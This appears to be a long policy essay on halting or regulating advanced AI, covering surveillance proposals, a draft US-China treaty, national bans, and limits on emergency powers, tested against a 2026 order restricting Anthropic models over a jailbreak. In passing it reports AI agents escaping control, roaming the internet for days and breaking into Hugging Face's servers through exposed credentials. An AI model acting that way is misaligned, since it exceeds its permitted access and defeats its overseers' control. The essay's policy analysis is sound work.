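Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless governments gain two abilities they now lack. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The first ability is preventive policing reliable enough to stop practically every attempt at mass destruction. The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their security interests tempt them to cheat. Bostrom thinks it plausible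 that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the penalty, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Halving that group might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because those remaining could still cause devastation with a sufficiently destructive technology.

To show what such policing might require, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that continuously uploads video and sound. AI interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, a government could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1 percent of world output. At the 2019 population, that would be about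 $1.1 trillion, more than half of world military spending that year.

Bostrom does not recommend building this system, and he chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He warns that constant surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system. He considers even a system that governments built but left switched off to be "turnkey totalitarianism". But he also warns that a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of notice, while the system would take years to build. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. However, a project that begins carefully may not stay careful. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, for example, became a basis for collecting nearly everyone's phone records.

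*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, the number of people who could cause one matters more. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips, so dangerous AI currently looks more like a real nuclear weapon than like the glass-and-battery bomb. Plans for a halt depend on dangerous AI remaining hard to build.

### A draft treaty

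The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked out the most detailed plan. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. The full text of a treaty to prevent this comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it, and it would regulate training runs by size:

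- Above 10^24 calculations, nobody could train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and training data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22, nobody would need permission.

The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could do only limited further training on them.

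Within 120 days, every country would have to locate all its clusters of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, but would have to house them in declared facilities that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small unmonitored cluster could not easily train a forbidden model. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its operator would have to switch it off. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

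These limits would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with fewer chips. The treaty would therefore restrict research on general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Several million people, perhaps tens of millions, know the basics.

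If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, members could move from sanctions to cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its AI hardware, even if that country had never signed.

### Licences and a ban in national law

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes something closer to ordinary regulation. Each country would turn its AI safety institute into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 calculations. A data centre would need another if it could perform more than 10^17 calculations a second, the capacity of about 100 H100s. Companies building applications on a licensed model would need the third, which would be approved automatically unless they made the model much more capable.

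The plan also bans certain abilities in models of any size, including escaping a test environment and improving other AI systems. The second ban would now outlaw everyday work at the leading developers, whose models write much of their code and do a growing share of their research. A safety board could order any model or application to shut down, and the plan includes no conditions for such an order or way to appeal it.

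In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before releasing the full text. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both oppose data centres, but that support for the bill was unclear.

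The bill's first definition of superintelligence covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Its second covers any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Prosecutors could argue that today's best models already meet the second definition. If they do, the agency would have to supervise their destruction. Anyone who developed or deployed such a system could face up to 20 years in prison.

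A ban in one country would not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill makes it American policy to seek international agreements, but it can't create them.

| | Draft treaty | ControlAI's plan | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A council of the United States and China | A national regulator and its safety board | A new US agency |
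| What it forbids | Training above 10^24 calculations and research towards superintelligence | Superintelligence and other listed abilities | Superintelligence, and for now all advanced development |
| Heaviest penalty | Military strikes | Deletion of models and prosecution | Dissolution of the company and prison |
| When it ends | When both countries agree | No date set | The pause ends once the agency has working rules, but the ban is permanent |

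### Could anyone remove the authority?

A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might also be strong enough to prevent anyone from abolishing it. *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, considers the extreme version of this fear and asks how a totalitarian government could last. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and Maoist China loosened their control because the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao were less committed to it. Foreign countries also threaten such regimes by competing with them and by showing their subjects that people elsewhere live better. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign countries to fear, so it would only have to ensure that each new leader stayed committed to totalitarian rule.

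Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 percent if it fell to one. Nobody can check such numbers, but the 250-fold gap shows how much he thought rival states reduced the risk.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman extended the argument to advanced AI in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). A regime could store its aims digitally, keep copies to correct errors and have AI systems enforce them, so it would no longer depend on a loyal successor. They argue that such a regime could last for millions of years. This strengthens the case for a halt, because a halt would deny would-be dictators the technology that solves their succession problem. But a halt agreed now would leave governments with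 today's models, which are already good enough to search through recordings of millions of people.

The draft treaty would leave the United States and China with their own armies, economies and laws, so it would not create a world government, and most of the rivalry that Caplan valued would survive. But countries would find it very hard to escape the council's control over AI. The treaty has no expiry date, and the council can loosen its rules only if both the United States and China agree, so either could prolong the halt after the danger had passed. Other countries could propose amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and could still be attacked if it resumed the forbidden work.

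Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the controls on data centres and researchers, but argue that the race would concentrate power far more, because one to ten people would probably control a superintelligence. The danger of a small group seizing power with AI is real, and a halt that worked would remove much of it. The comparison between a halt and today's light regulation is less clear than they suggest, because two of them, Barnett and Scher, earlier rated a halt no better than light regulation on the risk of lock-in. The two could reply that light regulation won't last and will probably give way to a national project.

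### Two rivals checking each other

Supporters can also point out that neither superpower would have to trust the other. Each would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the treaty's inspectors learned. Each could veto the technical staff's decisions, although the staff's director could tighten the rules for 30 days in an emergency. Neither country could easily use the treaty to hold back its rival while secretly racing ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missiles in much the same way, and that arrangement worked for years.

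Under the draft, a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the agreement of the whole council, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Xinjiang. The other country would then have to rely on its spies. The council also decides whether a military strike was justified, so the country that launched it could veto a finding against itself. Excluding the accused country from the vote would fix both problems, but the United States and China would probably not accept that rule.

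Mutual suspicion also protects the two superpowers better than it protects anyone else. A Brazilian laboratory would have no representative on the council. A Chinese researcher might have to answer American officials' questions while Chinese officials supervised the interview, supposedly to prevent misconduct. The whistleblower provisions protect individuals best. Countries would have to offer whistleblowers asylum, and secrecy agreements could not silence them. A researcher who knew of a hidden project could therefore expose a government as well as a company.

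### Watching data centres and watching people

Supporters also answer that inspecting buildings full of chips is nothing like making everyone wear a camera. That is true of the biggest sites. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to hide, and inspectors can count its chips without learning anything about anybody's phone or laptop. A moratorium on making new AI chips, described in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), would intrude even less. It would close some of the few dozen most advanced chip factories. Satellites could confirm that a factory had shut, and nobody would have to inspect any computing. Existing chips would stay in use, so the moratorium would slow AI rather than stop it.

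The distinction weakens as clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. To find a cluster of 20 chips, officials would have to go through sales records, question technicians and sometimes send the police. A university department or a small company could easily own that many.

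Data centre inspections can also expose personal information, because the training data that developers must submit may include health or banking records. The treaty requires inspectors to protect these records. Monitoring how people use existing models is a bigger problem. The treaty focuses on training because, in August 2025, models did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. They now do a growing share of that research, so a halt that began today would probably have to check what users were asking models to do. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on running models are more invasive than controls on training them.

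Training methods that need less computing would do the most damage to enforcement. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year, and Ball's figure implies fivefold. Suppose a government can safely leave at most 16 H100s unmonitored today. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a third of an H100's computing power, though its smaller memory would slow it down. The table shows how long it would take one chip to match what the 16 can do now. The two slower rates are hypothetical and illustrate the effect of a research ban.

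| Yearly fall in computing needed | One H100 matches today's 16 | One gaming card matches them |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Threefold | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.3-fold | 11 years | 15 years |
| 1.1-fold | 29 years | 41 years |

At the rates measured so far, a treaty covering data centres would have to cover home computers within four years. Real danger might come later, because MIRI's limit is meant to be cautious. But Barnett and colleagues list limits on sales of personal computers and gaming chips, and possibly compulsory monitoring of some of them, among the measures a halt might need. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

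Barnett and colleagues propose a research ban, which would protect computer owners' privacy by monitoring researchers instead. They rate tracking key researchers as technically ready now, but say that controls built into chips and monitoring of home computers lack even working prototypes. A government that had to impose a halt quickly would therefore find it easier to track researchers than to monitor how chips were used.

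The ban would also have to work extremely well, because MIRI's researchers think a halt might have to last for decades. Even if the ban slowed progress to 1.3-fold a year, a single H100 would match today's limit after about 11 years. The authorities would then have to monitor individual chips or let the halt fail.

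## Proposed limits: triggers, expiry dates, divided authority and review

A decades-long halt would need durable limits, and the plans for one leave out most of them. Lawyers and policy researchers have proposed limits for national emergency powers. The June 2026 order is a good case to test them on. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted two Anthropic models for 18 days over a jailbreak that Amazon had reported.

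### Objective triggers and independent findings

A trigger is objective if somebody other than the official who wants the power can confirm it. The Cato Institute wants states to require such a trigger before a governor can declare an AI emergency. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own warning would not be enough. Instead, a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved might have to find, for example, that AI had disrupted the power grid. The Atlantic Council proposes a similar rule for the federal government, which would let the Commerce Department restrict a model only on a written finding from CAISI, the department's model-testing office.

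This rule would probably have prevented the June order. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, American and British officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, so CAISI presumably had results to compare with Amazon's claim. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later judged even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, so they would have found it hard to write that the model had to be withdrawn.

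A finding that the jailbreak worked could have been truthful, so it would matter what question the finding had to answer. The Atlantic Council wants a published threshold that separates a patchable bug from a national security emergency. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who read Amazon's findings and thought the team had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI". A useful finding would state what the jailbreak lets an attacker do that other available models do not already allow.

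Cato's wording calls for independence only from the company whose system was involved. In June, the accuser also had a stake in the outcome because it was Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. CAISI is independent of both companies but is part of Lutnick's department.

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), a plan for dealing with terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, proposes the strictest trigger. It would allow a state of emergency only after an actual attack that killed many civilians and threatened to recur. Security services describe threats as serious and keep the evidence secret, so outsiders cannot judge a claim that danger is imminent. The Atlantic Council would similarly require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm". Nobody had reported an attack in June, so neither test would have allowed the order.

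Waiting for harm before using emergency powers is a poor rule for a model that could teach someone to make a pathogen, because the first attack might be catastrophic. Ackerman bases his trigger on the assumption that terrorism does not threaten the survival of Western democracies, and he accepts that looser rules may suit dangers that do. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction can therefore agree with his reasoning and still reject his trigger for AI.

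A duty to consult experts is much weaker than a duty to obtain their finding. Cato cites a model law that requires governors to consult the public health authority before declaring an emergency. The same words appear in the *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001), drafted by a team led by Lawrence Gostin of Georgetown University. The Act's next sentence lets the governor skip the consultation when the situation calls for "prompt and timely action", as officials would have said it did in June.

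Checking first takes time, however. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, complains that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a federal review agency that could examine an urgent claim in 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. Developers spend months testing their own models, but Rasser argues that the agency could work faster because it would only check one specific claim against results it already held from testing the model before release.

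That answer is convincing for June, when the claim concerned one technique. But in July, OpenAI's agents took only two days to get from exposed credentials into Hugging Face's servers. It would be safer to let officials act at once, with the order expiring automatically after 72 hours unless an independent finding had supported it by then. Under that rule, the June order would have ended on the evening of 15 June unless CAISI had backed it.

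### Narrow scope and graduated steps

Rasser would match the remedy to the danger, so that officials have choices between doing nothing and withdrawing a model.

| What the agency finds | What it can order |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditional release, narrower access, more logging |
| A high-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required repairs |
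| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, classified review and escalation to other agencies |

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique belongs in the first row, and Fable 5 would have stayed online while Anthropic trained its new classifier. But the White House adviser David Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable, which sounds more like the last row. Graduated remedies restrain an official only if someone else decides how serious the finding is.

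Factories have long used targeted shutdowns. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. The graduated steps in the AI Kill Switch Act follow the same idea.

A narrowly worded order can have broad effects. If Lutnick had barred only citizens of Russia and China, Anthropic would still have had to check every user's nationality, and might have switched the models off for everyone anyway. Officials should therefore have to consider what a company would need to do to comply.

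Cato also wants legislatures to list the tools a governor may use in an AI emergency. Many state emergency laws were written with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but they cover almost any "man-made" threat to life or property. They can let a governor suspend regulations or commandeer private property, and Cato would exclude both powers from AI emergencies.

Pacific Legal Foundation's *Emergency Power Limitation Act* (2024), a model law for states, adds a test of equal treatment. A court could strike down an emergency order partly because it treated similar groups or situations differently. Under a federal version, Anthropic could have argued in court that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws but stayed online. But the government could have met the test by taking GPT-5.5 offline too, so equal treatment works best alongside a rule that the remedy must be proportionate.

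### Expiry dates

The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. This limit would not have affected the June order, which ended on day 18. Cato proposes that a governor's emergency declaration lapse after about 14 days unless the legislature ratifies it. A federal version of that rule would have required Congress to vote by 26 June to keep the controls, four days before Lutnick lifted them.

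It also matters who can renew an emergency. Under the model health law, an emergency ends after 30 days, but the governor alone can renew it any number of times, and the legislature cannot vote to end it during the first 60 days. Cato would require a new vote and new evidence for each renewal. Even required votes can become routine. Ackerman notes that Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its creation, under a law that limits each emergency to a year but lets a simple majority renew it indefinitely. The renewals of section 215 also showed that a vote is a weak check when most legislators don't know what they are renewing.

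An official could also let an order lapse and issue the same one the next morning, so an expiry date needs a rule against reissuing an order on the same facts.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman proposes to prevent routine renewal by requiring larger majorities as an emergency continues. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

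The table applies this timetable to the June order, using the shorter option of two months for the first extension and assuming that every member votes.

| Deadline for the vote | Share needed | House votes (of 435) | Senate votes (of 100) | Order continues until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the executive acts on 12 June 2026 | None | None | None | 19 June |
| 19 June | Simple majority | 218 | 51 | 19 August |
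| 19 August | 60% | 261 | 60 | 19 October |
| 19 October | 70% | 305 | 70 | 19 December |
| 19 December, then every two months | 80% | 348 | 80 | 19 February 2027, then two months at a time |

The order would probably have survived the first vote, because Republicans controlled both houses and Ackerman expects a frightened legislature to approve the first request. The real order ended seven weeks before the second deadline, so the rule's main effect would have been to make Lutnick win votes within a week. As it was, the four House members who wrote to him on 18 June could ask for his evidence only by letter.

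The rising majorities would matter more in a longer emergency. A president who knows he will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the power mildly. Legislators can vote for the emergency at first and against extending it later without looking weak. A majority party would also find it harder to campaign on the emergency. If the June order had lasted into the autumn, keeping it in force through the midterm elections on 3 November would have required the support of 70 percent of both houses.

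Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that these votes are informed. The majority would choose each chair from three opposition nominees. The committees would see every document immediately and decide how much to publish. In June, this would have given the administration's critics Amazon's report within days.

South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires a simple majority for the first few months and 60 percent for each later extension of up to three months. Ackerman points out that the African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats in parliament, or 66.5 percent, so it could have renewed an emergency alone. This is why he wanted the higher steps.

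But the higher steps give a small minority a lot of power. At 80 percent, 88 House members could end emergency powers that everyone else thought necessary. A terrorist scare usually fades, but a stolen model could stay dangerous for years. Ackerman would answer that Congress should deal with a lasting danger by passing an ordinary law, which needs no such majority. Congress's power to pass ordinary laws also weakens his rule in the United States, because if Congress adopted the rule by statute, a later Congress could repeal it by simple majority.

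### Prompt court review and secret evidence

No court ruled on the June order before it ended, and decisions made under the Export Control Reform Act are exempt from the general statute people use to challenge federal agencies. The Pacific Legal Foundation's model law would have state courts speed up challenges to emergency orders, and Rasser wants Congress to include court review in any new power over AI.

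If a judge had been required to hear Anthropic within five days, the hearing would have taken place by 17 June. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter had given no specific details of the security concern, so the government would have had to put its case in writing, at least for the judge. That might have led to an earlier compromise.

Officials may have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, such as how they know that a foreign agency is using a jailbreak. A judge can read that evidence in a closed hearing, without the public present. British courts also use special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance. They see the secret material and argue against the government, but generally cannot discuss it with the person whose interests they represent. Anthropic might not have needed a special advocate, because it held a Top Secret facility clearance and its own cleared staff could perhaps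 have read the evidence. A start-up would be more likely to need one.

Courts often defer to the executive on security, as the D.C. Circuit did over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Ackerman doubts that immediate review of an emergency declaration would work, since the facts may change before the judges finish. He gives courts the simpler task of ruling that an emergency is over when the legislature has failed to renew it by the required majority. The same approach would help with AI, because a judge who would not overrule a secretary's judgment about cyber weapons can still see that CAISI made no finding or that the 30 days have run out.

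Faster courts could also help officials, because a judge on call could authorise a power cut the same night. Colgan and colleagues expect such cuts to end up in court.

### Published thresholds with classified tests

De Mooy would keep the government's tests secret but publish which capabilities trigger a review, what evidence officials need and how the NSA director decides. Before finishing training, a developer should be able to predict whether officials will review its model. De Mooy accepts a compute threshold only as a first screen.

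A review would have a maximum length, and the developer could release the model when the time ran out. It could end in only five ways, each with written reasons:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal authority

Each year, the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. If the government repeatedly failed to report, the scheme would go back to Congress for renewal.

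These rules concern review before release, so they would not have stopped an order against a model already on sale. They might still have improved the talks on 12 June. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor, while officials thought it was serious. With a published scale, both would have had to argue from the same measure. Instead, Lutnick announced on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no public standard defined what approval meant (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

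Export officials can publish a limit on encryption because anyone can measure the length of a key, but hacking ability has no such unit. If the published description of that ability is vague enough to cover new dangers, officials keep most of their discretion. If it is precise, a developer can stay just below the limit.

### Dividing the decision

Frazier and Lisa Klaassen warn that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would decide to use them. Dividing the decision would prevent the official who declares a danger from also holding the power that follows. Ackerman gives the example of the Roman Republic, where the consuls, its chief executives, could appoint a dictator in a crisis but could not appoint themselves. A dictator's term lasted at most six months, and none of the roughly ninety dictators Rome appointed over three hundred years stayed longer.

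In June Lutnick signed the order, chose the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and announced the end of the controls. The Atlantic Council proposes splitting this work among three offices: CAISI would review models, the export control bureau would enforce restrictions, and the cybersecurity agency CISA would supply information about threats. It also says the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer, because companies may stop sharing information that could lead to an order against them.

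All three offices answer to the president, who approved the June order. Rasser would therefore turn CAISI into an agency with protected funding and leaders who serve fixed, staggered terms. Even that might not make it independent, since the Supreme Court has in recent years widened the president's power to dismiss agency heads.

Leicht wants to place some authority outside the executive. He would keep civilian agencies involved alongside the intelligence services, have Congress pass a law soon, and build up outside evaluators until they test models better than the NSA does. Intelligence officials could then no longer argue that only they have the expertise. Leicht prefers the FRONTIER Act, partly because it provides for such evaluators, though the new power it gives the commerce secretary would concentrate authority as well as divide it.

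Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before Lutnick's letter. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the four risks he wanted tested: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research automated enough to speed up the other three. If an outside body had publicly disagreed with the government in June, the order would have been harder to defend, but only a legal veto would have stopped it. A veto can also block a necessary order, as can divided signatures on chips.

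A new agency could also fall under the influence of the companies it judges. Rasser replies that this had already happened in June, when the outcome depended on which chief executive had which secretary's phone number. His proposed safeguards include unclassified findings, limits on moving between the agency and the industry, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of company fees. But if evaluators compete, developers may choose the most lenient one, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before 2008.

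Funding may matter more than any of these rules. Rasser puts CAISI's total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, for roughly 30 staff, and cites proposals for $84 million to $100 million a year. An agency that could not afford its own staff and compute would depend on the company whose model it was testing.

### Keeping safety powers away from safeguards

An official can use a security power to press a developer to make its model less safe, as the Pentagon did when it threatened and then excluded Anthropic. The digital rights group EFF estimates that those sanctions would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars without the court injunction.

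Congress could forbid officials from using an emergency order, export licence or procurement exclusion to make a developer remove a safeguard, or to punish a developer for keeping one. The Atlantic Council similarly proposes a statute defining what the government may and may not demand of AI developers. The ban would not have affected the June order, because officials wanted stronger safeguards and got them. It would have mattered in the Pentagon dispute, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling on trained refusals has made it more important.

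The ban would need exceptions, because testers have to switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and approved defenders use versions that refuse less. A developer could also call any inconvenient contract term a safeguard. A short list of protected safeguards in the statute, such as refusals to help with mass-casualty weapons or mass surveillance, would be easier to enforce. The government could still buy from another supplier.

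### Compensation for wrongful orders

Ackerman proposes paying everyone the police detain by mistake in a terrorism emergency, with the money coming from the budget of the officials running the emergency. This would give those officials a reason to find out quickly who was innocent. Canada's Emergencies Act already requires compensation for people injured by emergency measures. The model health law pays owners for property the state takes, but not for a facility the state closes on reasonable suspicion of danger.

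An AI developer under a shutdown order is in a similar position to the closed facility, and its customers have an even weaker claim to compensation. In June, a duty to pay compensation might have made Lutnick ask for better evidence before acting. But the sums could be large enough to deter officials from ever acting. If a model earned $10 million a day (an invented figure), full compensation for an 18-day shutdown would be $180 million, nearly twice the yearly budget that some reformers want for CAISI.

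A narrower rule would pay compensation only when officials had skipped a required step, such as the independent finding. An honest mistake would then not bankrupt their agency. Congress might refund the agency anyway, though Ackerman thinks officials would be unwise to count on a full refund.

### Whistleblowers and independent testers

Several of these limits work only if someone outside the government learns the facts. CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards, but the public heard this from Anthropic on the day the controls ended. A protected right to take such a disagreement to Congress might have made it public in the first week. Leicht thinks whistleblower protection will matter more as developers and the military work more closely together, and it should cover the employees of both.

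Leicht also mentions the National Transportation Safety Board as a model. The board can demand evidence after a plane crash but cannot regulate airlines, so its findings give nobody control over the industry. He would like outside groups to have similar powers. An AI version would have been better suited to the Hugging Face attack than to the June order, which followed a test, not an accident.

Independent testers need protection. Amazon's researchers had a very large company behind them, but a freelance researcher who jailbreaks a model risks losing their account or facing legal threats. Anthropic lets researchers submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. This helps Anthropic fix flaws, but the reports go to the company with the strongest interest in calling them minor. If researchers could send a copy to CAISI, officials would hear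 about flaws from people other than Anthropic's business partners. A few researchers might sell what they found to attackers, so the protection should cover only those who first report the flaw privately.

### How the limits compare

| Limit | Likely effect on the June order | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent finding | No order, or one that ended within days | Delay, if officials must wait for it |
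| Graduated steps | Fable 5 stayed online during the repair | Officials can exaggerate the danger |
| 30-day expiry | None | Routine renewal |
| Rising majorities | A vote within a week | A small minority can end a necessary order |
| Prompt court review | Written evidence, perhaps an earlier compromise | Judges may defer to security claims |
| Published thresholds | Clearer talks before the letter | Developers can aim just below them |
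| Divided authority | Depends on whether the second body is independent | Deadlock, or capture of a new agency |
| Ban on removing safeguards | None | Disputes over what counts as a safeguard |
| Compensation | More caution, perhaps | Officials may hesitate in a real emergency |
| Protection for insiders and testers | Earlier news of CAISI's view | Leaks of dangerous details |

Congress would have to make any new procedure the only lawful way to take a released model off the market. Otherwise, officials could turn to a statute without these limits, as they did after losing the tariff case. Executive rules cannot reliably make the procedure exclusive because a later administration can undo them as easily as this one made them, as the Atlantic Council points out.

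Leicht would accept an imperfect law now because he expects officials to gain more power while Congress waits. He concedes that laws passed in haste, such as the PATRIOT Act, have tended to strengthen the executive. A short law could reduce that danger by letting officials issue an emergency order at once but ending it after 72 hours unless an independent finding supports it. The law could also bar officials from reissuing the order on the same facts or using other powers to get the same result. Congress could decide later who accredits the evaluators and how large the agency's budget should be.
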